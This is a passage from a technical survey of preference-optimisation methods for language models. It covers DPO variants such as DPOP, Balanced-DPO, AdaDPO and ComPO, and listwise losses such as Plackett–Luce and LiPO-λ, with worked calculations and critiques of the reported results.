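Another approach is to look for the reasons in the dataset itself. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to express the difference between the embeddings of a pair's two responses with a few features. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild such vectors from a few active features at a time. A language model describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates how strongly the feature predicts the raters' choices, controlling for the difference in length between the responses.

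The method used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. Its AUC averaged 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. AUC measures how well a model's predictions separate the two possible choices, and guessing scores 0.5, so the readable features capture about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The datasets exclude questions with objectively correct answers, for which embeddings are a poor guide.

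Annotators' explanations of their choices also partly match the features. In one dataset, 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Movva and colleagues caution that the features may only correlate with people's choices. The same limit applies to reward models built from sparse features, because a sensible label and a strong correlation do not show that changing a feature would change a person's choice. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten leading features for a truthfulness dataset concern whether a statement is correct, while *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts its features by their correlation with human preference.

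Feature analysis can nevertheless reveal conflicts between datasets that one pooled score would hide. In LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers that chance by 14 points. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two learns from contradictory labels. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data and trained a reward model on the result, its safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. This is causal evidence that the labels affected what the reward model learned, but it does not establish why the original users voted as they did.

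## Correcting a pairwise loss

Many corrections keep the preference pairs but change the weight of each response's log-probability in the update. As before, $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Their weights are $d_w$ and $d_l$, so a training step moves the parameters along $d_w a-d_l b$. DPO fixes the ratio $d_w/d_l$ at 1. Yuan and colleagues use this ratio to compare ten losses, and it also explains much of what newer corrections do.

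### Stopping the chosen response from falling

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the DPO margin $\hat m$ whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\left(\hat m-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

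Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 30 while that of the rejected response falls by 50. DPO's margin is 2 and its loss is 0.13. With $\lambda=0.05$, DPOP subtracts $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$ from the margin, which raises the loss to 0.47.

While the penalty is active, the weight ratio is $1+\lambda/\beta$. For a pair with $\|a\|^2=4$, $\|b\|^2=9$ and $\langle a,b\rangle=5$, one small step has these effects:

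| $\lambda$ | Weight ratio | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 1 | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| 0.1 | 2 | +0.030 | +0.010 |

A strong penalty therefore makes the rejected response more likely as well, which could be the worse mistake in safety training.

DPOP's penalty is zero until the chosen response falls below its starting probability. A common alternative adds an ordinary fine-tuning term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, outside the sigmoid. The ratio of the gradient weight on the chosen response to that on the rejected response is then $1+\lambda/\bigl(\beta(1-\sigma(\hat m))\bigr)$, which grows with the margin $\hat m$ as the model learns the pair. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the ratio is 2 at a margin of 0 and 11.5 at a margin of 3, so training gradually becomes ordinary fine-tuning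 on the chosen response.

Both corrections reuse log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so they add almost no computation. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR summaries, both raised the chosen log-probability, but that increase does not show whether the summaries improved. Both also hold back a policy that already writes better answers than the chosen one. Imitating one answer can reduce the diversity of the policy's output.

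### Normalised and sparse updates

A fixed $\lambda$ cannot suit every pair, because the safe weight ratio depends on the two gradients. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its length:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat m)\bigr)\left(\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right).$$

If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, the chosen log-probability now changes in proportion to $\|a\|(1-\rho)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-\|b\|(1-\rho)$. Because $\rho \le 1$, the update never lowers the chosen log-probability or raises the rejected one, to first order. For the pair in the table, the rule sets the weight ratio to 1.5.

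The price is computation. The rule needs the length of each response's own gradient, whereas DPO obtains a whole batch's gradient in one backward pass. Normalising two batch averages would be cheaper, but the guarantee would then cover only the averages. Progress is also slow on pairs with nearly parallel gradients, since $1-\rho$ is close to zero. And when the policy is almost certain of a response, its gradient is tiny, so dividing by the length magnifies whatever noise is left. (NormBT, the distance correction for reward models, has a similar weakness on near-ties.)

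Yuan and colleagues' other suggestion, sparse preference optimization, compares only the tokens that matter. In "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and its negative counterpart, that would be the first word. The method learns a score $u^i$ for each token $i$ and keeps the token if the score reaches a threshold $r$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i:\,u_w^i\ge r}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x,y_w^{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^i\mid x,y_w^{<i})}-\sum_{i:\,u_l^i\ge r}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x,y_l^{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^i\mid x,y_l^{<i})}\right)+\eta\,(\text{number of tokens kept}).$$

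A steep sigmoid stands in for the threshold so that the scores can receive gradients.

The idea fits the finding that shared words cause much of the entanglement, but this loss has two problems. When training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is initially zero, so the preference term gives the scores no gradient. Only the penalty then changes them, and it pushes them toward masking out every token. Later, training can lower the loss by masking out chosen tokens whose probability has fallen, which would hide likelihood displacement from the loss without preventing it. A mask fixed in advance, for example by comparing the two responses word by word, would avoid both problems.

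### Fine-tuning inside the preference loop

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, combine fine-tuning and DPO in a bilevel problem, which means that one optimisation contains another. They split the parameters into the main network $\phi$ and a small adapter $\theta$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,\phi)-\min_{\phi'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,\phi')\Bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\|b\|-\|a\|)\bigr].$$

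The fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the negative log-probability of good responses. The second term measures how far the main network is from the best fine-tuned network for the current adapter. The algorithm approximates that best network by taking several fine-tuning steps on a copy before each update.

As written, the last term guards against the chosen response becoming less likely, although Jian and colleagues describe it as guarding against the rejected response becoming more likely. The term penalises $\|b\|$ exceeding $\|a\|$, and a pair can lower the likelihood of its own chosen response only in that case. The likelihood of a rejected response can rise only if $\|a\|$ is larger.

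They also claim to prove that DPO always widens the difference between the two probabilities. DPO widens the difference between the log-probabilities, but the difference between the probabilities can shrink. For example, if the pair in the DPOP table starts at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, a DPO step lowers them by about 0.005 and 0.004. The proof gets an inequality backwards when the two gradients point in similar directions.

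The method did well on GSM8K's mathematics problems:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then the bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

Mathematics is a favourable case because the chosen solutions are correct. But the bilevel method also fine-tunes on good responses throughout, so we cannot tell from these figures how much its more elaborate structure contributes. That structure takes a lot of computation and memory, since each update requires several extra fine-tuning steps and a second copy of the main network, and a penalty on gradient lengths requires second derivatives.

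### Replacing the KL penalty

Another option is to replace the KL penalty in the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO with a different f-divergence. Let $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. An f-divergence averages some function $f(u)$ over the reference model's responses, and the KL divergence is the case $f(u)=u\log u$. Repeating the DPO derivation with a different $f$ gives an implicit reward of $\beta f'(u)$, up to a constant that cancels within each pair.

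A simple example is the chi-squared divergence, with $f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$. The margin becomes $\beta(u_w-u_l)$, so if both responses become half as likely, a positive margin halves and the loss rises. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the chosen response to become at least 20 times as likely.

This choice has drawbacks. The derivation assumes that every response keeps a positive probability, but the best policy under a chi-squared penalty may give some responses zero probability. The loss also pushes on a log-probability in proportion to $u$. If a response's log-probability has fallen by 20, $u$ is about two billionths, and the loss hardly pushes it back up.

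*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* extends the search to functions $f$ that are not convex. Such losses need no extra passes through the network, but they lose the guarantee from strict convexity that the objective has a single best policy and that $f'(u)$ rises with $u$. Without convexity, each new function needs its own proof, and an implicit reward may fall as its response becomes more likely.

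### The gradient-imbalance argument

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, locate DPO's main fault elsewhere. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities, $P_w$ and $P_l$. The derivatives have sizes

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat m))}{P_w}\quad\text{for the chosen response and}\quad\frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat m))}{P_l}\quad\text{for the rejected one,}$$

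so the first is $P_l/P_w$ times the second.

In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) build on the same ratio. In their example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10, the rejected one has 0.02, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The ratio is 1 to 5, so they conclude that DPO suppresses the rejected response five times as strongly as it promotes the chosen one.

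The arithmetic is right, but training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by

$$\nabla_\theta P=P\,\nabla_\theta\log P.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the derivatives in the example are 0.46 and 2.30 in size. Multiplying them by the probabilities, 0.10 and 0.02, gives 0.046 in both cases, so the two log-probability gradients have equal weight in the update. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced in this sense, but they aim to correct the imbalance between probabilities.

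The resulting changes in probability even favour the chosen response. Suppose the responses are single tokens and training adjusts the softmax inputs directly. Under the simplifying assumptions of Ma and colleagues, DPO raises the chosen response's input and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, the chosen response's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.1096 and the rejected one's falls from 0.02 to 0.0179. The gain is more than four times the loss.

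A real imbalance can still arise if $a$ and $b$ have different lengths. In the one-token example, with the remaining probability spread over many tokens, the lengths are about 0.90 and 0.99, which is far from a ratio of 1 to 5. The gradients of long responses can differ much more in size, but $P_l/P_w$ does not measure that difference. The argument therefore does not show a fault in DPO, although the remedies based on it might help for other reasons.

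### Balanced-DPO

Balanced-DPO, the main method of Ma and colleagues, multiplies the chosen log-ratio by $\lambda_w$ and the rejected one by $1-\lambda_w$, where

$$\lambda_w=\frac{\log P_l}{\log P_w+\log P_l}.$$

Chen and colleagues describe this as a batch-wide factor, but the formula gives each pair its own. The ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected one's is $\log P_l/\log P_w$. Since a response's log-probability is roughly proportional to its length, a chosen response half as long as the rejected one gets about twice the weight. In practice, the method mostly corrects for length. It resembles SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length and uses no reference model.

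Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets. On SafeRLHF, the safety rate was 68.2% with DPO and 86.2% with Balanced-DPO, which also had a higher helpfulness score. On HH, Balanced-DPO raised the safety rate from DPO's 78.3% to 81.9% and barely changed helpfulness.

These gains are large, but comparing Balanced-DPO with DPO at the same nominal $\beta$ mixes the effect of reweighting with that of weaker regularization toward the reference model. When the two responses are equally likely, both multipliers are 1/2, so Balanced-DPO is DPO with half the value of $\beta$.

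Two simpler variants provide better evidence on whether imbalance is the problem. Both give extra weight to the chosen log-ratio when the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. When it is less likely, the symmetric variant reduces the weight, while the asymmetric variant leaves it at DPO's level. The symmetric variant balances the derivatives more fully, so it should work better if imbalance is the problem. But on SafeRLHF its safety rate was 67.6%, slightly below DPO's, and its validation loss sometimes jumped. The asymmetric variant reached 77.7%. The improvement seems to have come from the extra weight on the chosen response rather than from balancing the derivatives.

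### AdaDPO

AdaDPO keeps $\beta$ on the rejected log-ratio and uses a separate coefficient on the chosen one. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, this coefficient is

$$\beta_w=\beta\cdot\min\left(2,\;\frac{(P_w/R_w)^{1/|y_w|}}{(P_l/R_l)^{1/|y_l|}}\right),$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the reference model's probabilities and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The code treats $\beta_w$ as a constant when differentiating. Without the exponents and the ceiling of 2, the example's coefficient would be $5\beta$, and the update would point in the same direction as that of the chi-squared loss.

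The exponents are needed because the probabilities of whole responses differ enormously. If two 400-token responses have log-ratios of 0 and −40, the full correction would multiply $\beta$ by $e^{40}$, while the per-token version would multiply it by $e^{0.1}$, about 1.1.

The unequal coefficients also make the loss sensitive to both log-ratios falling together. If both log-ratios in this example drop by another 200, DPO's margin stays at $40\beta$, but AdaDPO's shrinks to about $19\beta$. This sensitivity could counteract displacement. But the multiplier drops below 1 when the policy has moved towards the rejected response, so AdaDPO gives the chosen response less relative weight on the pairs that the policy is getting wrong.

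Chen and colleagues compared the two losses over 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, which makes their DPO baseline unusually strong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with these best results:

| Measure | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.01 | 8.03 |

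AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Its answers were shorter in 12. The advantage is probably real on AlpacaEval, but it is small and does not appear on the other two benchmarks.

The method adds almost no computation, but its ceiling has to be tuned. Chen and colleagues describe the method as robust to ceilings between 1.5 and 2.5. In their test at $\beta=0.01$, however, the length-corrected win rate was 44.2% with a ceiling of 2, 40.5% with 2.5 and 34.9% with 10. Lowering the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 reduced the length-corrected rate only to 43.7%, but it reduced the raw win rate from 42.7% to 37.3%. Such differences are larger than AdaDPO's gain over DPO. They also suggest that many pairs reach the ceiling and that correcting the supposed imbalance more fully makes the model worse.

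### ComPO and pairs with similar likelihoods

CHES filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement, along with anything useful in them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) extends comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO), a method presented at NeurIPS 2025 for learning from difficult pairs without differentiating a preference loss on them.

1. Set aside every pair whose two log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. Train with DPO on the rest.
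2. Take a pair that was set aside and try 1,600 to 1,800 tiny random changes to the weights of the model's output layer.
3. Record −1 for each change that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Record +1 for any other result.
4. Multiply each random direction by its recorded answer, add them up, and rescale the sum to length 1. Set its smallest entries to zero.
5. If more than 20% of the answers were −1, move the output layer in the direction opposite to this sum, by an amount proportional to the share of −1 answers. Otherwise skip the pair.

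The paper calls the pairs in step 1 noisy but notes that their labels are not necessarily wrong. The criterion is crude, because two unrelated answers can have the same log-probability by coincidence and two near-copies can differ by more than 3. Removing these pairs from DPO training made little difference to the results, so they may not be especially harmful.

A little geometry shows what the one-bit answers measure. For very small changes, a direction succeeds if it has a positive inner product with $a$ and a negative one with $b$. By symmetry, the successful directions average out along

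$$\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|},$$

which is the normalised update of Yuan and colleagues. With enough samples, ComPO therefore moves both probabilities the right way for the same reason that the normalised update does.

The share of successful directions is the angle between $a$ and $b$ divided by 360°, so the 20% threshold requires an angle of at least 72°. The pair in the DPOP table has an angle of 34°, so only 9% of directions would succeed and ComPO would skip it. The method tends to skip the pairs with the most entangled gradients, which are also the most prone to displacement. Across ten tested pairs, the average number of successes ranged from 242 to 591. If each test used the default 1,600 directions, three of the pairs fell below the threshold.

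### ComPO's guarantee

The convergence theorem assumes a hidden objective $f$ that is smooth, is bounded below, and has gradients dominated by about $s$ of the model's $d$ parameters. It also assumes that the recorded answer for any two models is −1 exactly when the second has the lower $f$. Under these conditions, a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough, with high probability, to visit at least one model where the gradient of $f$ is shorter than $\epsilon$. The number of comparisons per step is roughly proportional to $s\log(2d/s)$, so it grows only slowly with the size of the model.

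The agreement condition generally cannot hold. Take three models that give the chosen and rejected responses these log-probabilities:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −50 |
| B | −48 | −49 |
| C | −49 | −51 |

Going from A to B raises both log-probabilities, and going from B to A lowers both. The answer is +1 in both directions, so neither model can have a lower $f$ than the other, and their values must be equal. The same reasoning makes B and C equal. But going from A to C raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, so C must have a lower value than A. No function satisfies all three requirements, so the theorem cannot apply to any network that can produce such models.

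The practical algorithm also departs from the theory. Mistral 7B's output layer has about 130 million weights, and 1,600 directions would be enough only if roughly 100 of them dominated the gradient, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were as low as 1. Without such sparsity, and with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular, the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.002 with the ideal one. Step 4 doesn't appear to remove the noise, since ComPO keeps 1.18% of the entries and a purely random vector of this size would have about 1.2% above the threshold.

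An update can still improve the pair's log-probabilities, because the random part is almost perpendicular to both gradients. In one test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changed in the same directions in repeated trials. The changes are very small for the amount of computation.

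### ComPO's results and cost

The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the similar pairs | With ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

The figure for Mistral-7B-Instruct matches the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper. Those runs average 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain over DPO is 0.9 points instead of 2. On Arena-Hard, the same model's win rate fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5%. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.7 to 7.7 after 100 rounds of small updates, although DPO training on the entire dataset had added only 0.2. A difference in evaluation seems a more likely explanation than the updates. ComPO also improved three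 finished SimPO models on AlpacaEval, by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

The online version generates new responses to prompts and takes smaller steps when the policy has drifted far from the reference model. It can also revisit pairs that recently passed the 20% threshold. With both additions, Gemma-3-4B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 57.7% to 63.7%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 0.9 points and Qwen3-4B-Base 1.8. The paper proves a performance bound for a version that rejects any step beyond a fixed KL limit. The tested version has no such limit, so the bound does not cover it.

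ComPO's main advantage is that it uses less memory. It used about 23 GB per GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 77 GB for DPO on different hardware. But it is slow. Testing 600 directions took 50 seconds on 30 GPUs, so 100 updates with 1,600 directions each would take nearly four hours, or about 110 GPU-hours. Anyone with access to the weights could avoid most of this work, because the output layer's gradient has a simple formula that uses only the network's final hidden states and predicted probabilities. One forward pass per response would give the exact direction that ComPO estimates from 1,600 trials.

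### The strength of the DPO baseline

The reported gains depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO has a length-corrected win rate of 32.6% in the ComPO experiments and 46.4% after the sweep by Chen and colleagues. The setups differ in more than tuning, possibly including their versions of UltraFeedback, but the 14-point gap is several times larger than either method's improvement. In the experiments of Jian and colleagues, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's GSM8K score by nine points. A low enough learning rate would have kept the score close to its original value, so the DPO baseline was probably far from its best.

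A fairer test would tune the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each loss and include DPO with a constant weight ratio, such as 1.2 for every pair. This control adds no computation per step. If it performs as well as a method that computes a new ratio for each pair, the benefit comes from giving chosen responses more weight in general, and the more complicated formula is unnecessary.

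## Training on ranked lists

Many pairwise datasets, including InstructGPT's, begin as rankings that the developers split into pairs. A listwise loss skips that step and uses three or more responses to one prompt together. A ranking of eight responses implies 28 comparisons. Using them all makes gradients less noisy, but by less than 28 separately collected comparisons would, because comparisons from one ranking are not independent.

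### The Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If three responses have scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\Pr(1\succ2\succ3)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}},$$

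and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}=-r_1-r_2+\log\bigl(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}\bigr)+\log\bigl(e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}\bigr).$$

With only two responses, the rater makes a single choice, whose probability is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

Write $p_i$ for the predicted probability that the rater picks response $i$ first out of three, and $q=\sigma(r_2-r_3)$ for the predicted probability that response 2 beats response 3. The derivatives are

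$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_1}=-(1-p_1),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_2}=p_2-(1-q),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_3}=p_3+(1-q).$$

Gradient descent raises the top score and lowers the bottom one. The middle score can move either way, because that response is ranked below the top one but above the bottom one. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. A step then changes the three scores in proportion to +0.335, +0.024 and −0.359, respectively.

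Lambert gives the early Starling models as an example of RLHF with a reward model trained on the Plackett–Luce loss. Rafailov and colleagues derive a DPO version by replacing the scores with implicit rewards. Preference ranking optimization (PRO), from Feifan Song and colleagues, also trains the policy with a Plackett–Luce loss.

### Prompt-specific constants

Adding 5 to all three scores multiplies every numerator and denominator by $e^5$, so the probability stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as with pairs. *PACER* (2026), a paper on learning causal relationships from data, proves that the derivatives of a Plackett–Luce log-probability always sum to zero. The three updates in the example also sum to zero (0.335 + 0.024 − 0.359 = 0).

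A ranking of five responses to one prompt, like a set of pairs, provides evidence only about the differences between their scores. It cannot show how good they are compared with responses to another prompt, so training on longer lists does not teach a model an absolute reward scale.

Ratings can supply that information if raters use the same standard for every prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that a regression loss on ratings penalises a uniform shift in a prompt's scores, while a pairwise loss does not. Rankings that mix prompts could also supply it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that its analysis extends to lists whose items answer different prompts. But raters would then have to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a legal explanation.

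Because of this invariance, the Plackett–Luce loss in DPO does not change if all eight responses in a list become a thousand times less likely. Training on lists therefore does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement.

### How much noise a ranking removes

Suppose three equally good responses have equal scores. If one rater ranks them, the Bradley–Terry loss summed over all three pairs pushes the top score up by 1 and the bottom score down by 1, and leaves the middle one unchanged. This update is all noise, and its squared length is 2. If three raters each label a different pair instead, each label pushes one score up by 0.5 and another down by 0.5, and the expected squared length of the total is 1.5. The ranking gives a noisier update because its pairwise labels constrain one another, since A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C.

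For $K$ equally good responses, the same calculation gives a ranking $(K+1)/3$ times the label noise of $K(K-1)/2$ independent labels, with the same expected gradient. With the all-pairs loss, a ranking is therefore worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent comparisons. The Plackett–Luce loss uses the ranking as efficiently as possible if raters really follow the model. It makes a ranking worth $2(K-H_K)$ comparisons, where $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$.

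| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with all-pairs loss | Worth with Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 9.3 | 10.6 |

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, say that treating rankings as pairs is inherently less efficient. This is true under the Plackett–Luce model, but the advantage of the full likelihood is only 13% for eight responses and could easily disappear if raters depart from the model.

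Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that both estimators converge and that the full likelihood has lower variance in large samples. Their finite-sample guarantee looks worse for the full likelihood, with a factor that grows as $K^4$, but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with lists of four and nine items and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller estimation error, and the gap was larger for lists of nine. The simulated raters followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, which is the best case for the full likelihood.

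Real rankings may contain less information than the table implies. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that pairs with no response in common are fully independent under the model. A list of eight responses can be split into four such pairs. But the paper warns that this independence may be an artefact of the model, because one person is unlikely to make several judgements independently. A rater who likes long answers will favour them in all 28 comparisons, and only labels from other raters can average that preference out.

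Overlapping pairs can also cause overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when they shuffled the pairs from each ranking into one large dataset. They instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, which also let the network process each response only once.

For a fixed number of responses, longer lists mean fewer prompts. A batch of 64 responses can hold 32 separate pairs or eight lists of eight. According to the table, the eight lists are equivalent to 75 independent comparisons, so their label variance is less than half that of the pairs. But they cover a quarter as many prompts, so the variance from prompt selection is four times as large. The lists have lower total variance only if the true gradient's variance between prompts is less than about a fifth of one pair's label variance. When 60% of raters prefer one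 response and the model is untrained, the squared average push is 0.01 and the label variance is 0.24, so lists should help. At a preference rate of 90%, these values are 0.16 and 0.09, and more prompts may be better.

Studies of list losses for language models have mostly reported win rates, human ratings and rank correlations, so there is little direct evidence on gradient variance. A developer could get such evidence by comparing the gradient noise scales of the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses on the same lists.

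### LiPO-λ

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) borrow the losses in *LiPO* from learning to rank, the field that studies how search engines order documents. Each response has a label $\psi$ between 0 and 1, such as its average probability of beating the others in the list. They observe that losses that use only the rank order treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

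Their main method, LiPO-λ, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair but gives each pair its own weight. With $s_i$ for a response's implicit reward, the loss for one prompt is

$$\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr),\qquad\Delta_{ij}=\bigl|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\bigr|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the response's position when the implicit rewards order the list. The weight measures how much a standard ranking score, discounted cumulative gain, would change if the two responses swapped positions. For labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the policy already ranks in that order, base-2 logarithms give these weights:

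| Pair of labels | Difference in label terms | Difference in position terms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.369 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.045 |

(Another base would multiply every weight by the same number.)

Labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would make all three weights about 40 times smaller, so near-ties add little noise. The weights also depend on the policy's current ranking. If the policy ranked the three responses in reverse order, the weight for the pair labeled 0.9 and 0.5 would fall to 0.059, and the weight for the pair labeled 0.5 and 0.1 would rise to 0.126.

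Liu and colleagues also test a softmax loss. It divides the labels by their sum and trains the softmax of the scores to match the result. Its targets in the example are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, so it stops widening the gap between the best and worst scores at $\log 9\approx2.2$. The four losses push the scores differently even when the scores start out almost equal and in the right order:

| Loss | Label 0.9 | Label 0.5 | Label 0.1 |
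|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs Bradley–Terry | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Softmax | +0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.28 | −0.06 | −0.22 |

The losses differ more on longer lists. Suppose eight responses have almost equal scores and a rater mistakenly swaps two adjacent responses in the ranking. With the Plackett–Luce loss, swapping the two worst changes their updates seven times as much as swapping the two best. The all-pairs loss is equally sensitive to both mistakes. In LiPO-λ, the position part of the weight is about 20 times as large for the top two as for the bottom two. A policy normally has to write one good answer, so the order of the worst responses matters least.

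### The 2024 tests of LiPO

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters that is small and dated by 2026 standards. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare them in pairs. The DPO baseline used all the pairs. For TL;DR summaries and the Anthropic helpfulness dialogues, the table gives win rates against the datasets' target texts and the results of a human evaluation.

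| Measure | All-pairs DPO | Plackett–Luce DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, reward model as judge | 88.52% | 88.27% | 90.60% |
| TL;DR, PaLM 2 as judge | 67.09% | 67.13% | 68.26% |
| TL;DR, people's first choice | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| TL;DR, people's rating out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Dialogue, reward model as judge | 91.11% | 90.61% | 92.60% |
| Dialogue, PaLM 2 as judge | 44.80% | 43.25% | 47.90% |
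| Dialogue, people's first choice | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Dialogue, people's rating out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.72 |

The plain list loss did not beat all-pairs DPO. Liu and colleagues think this is because it enforces a complete order without regard to the label values. LiPO-λ came first on every measure, though its lead on TL;DR with PaLM 2 as judge is within the margin of error. The reward-model win rates are less reliable than the other results because the same model labelled the training data and selected the checkpoints. The human evaluation is stronger evidence, especially for the summaries.

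With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the reward-model win rates on TL;DR were 96.2%, 96.0% and 97.3%, in the order of the table's columns. Another test used human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the comparisons and all-pairs DPO won 25.5%, a difference of only two or three answers across 155 test prompts.

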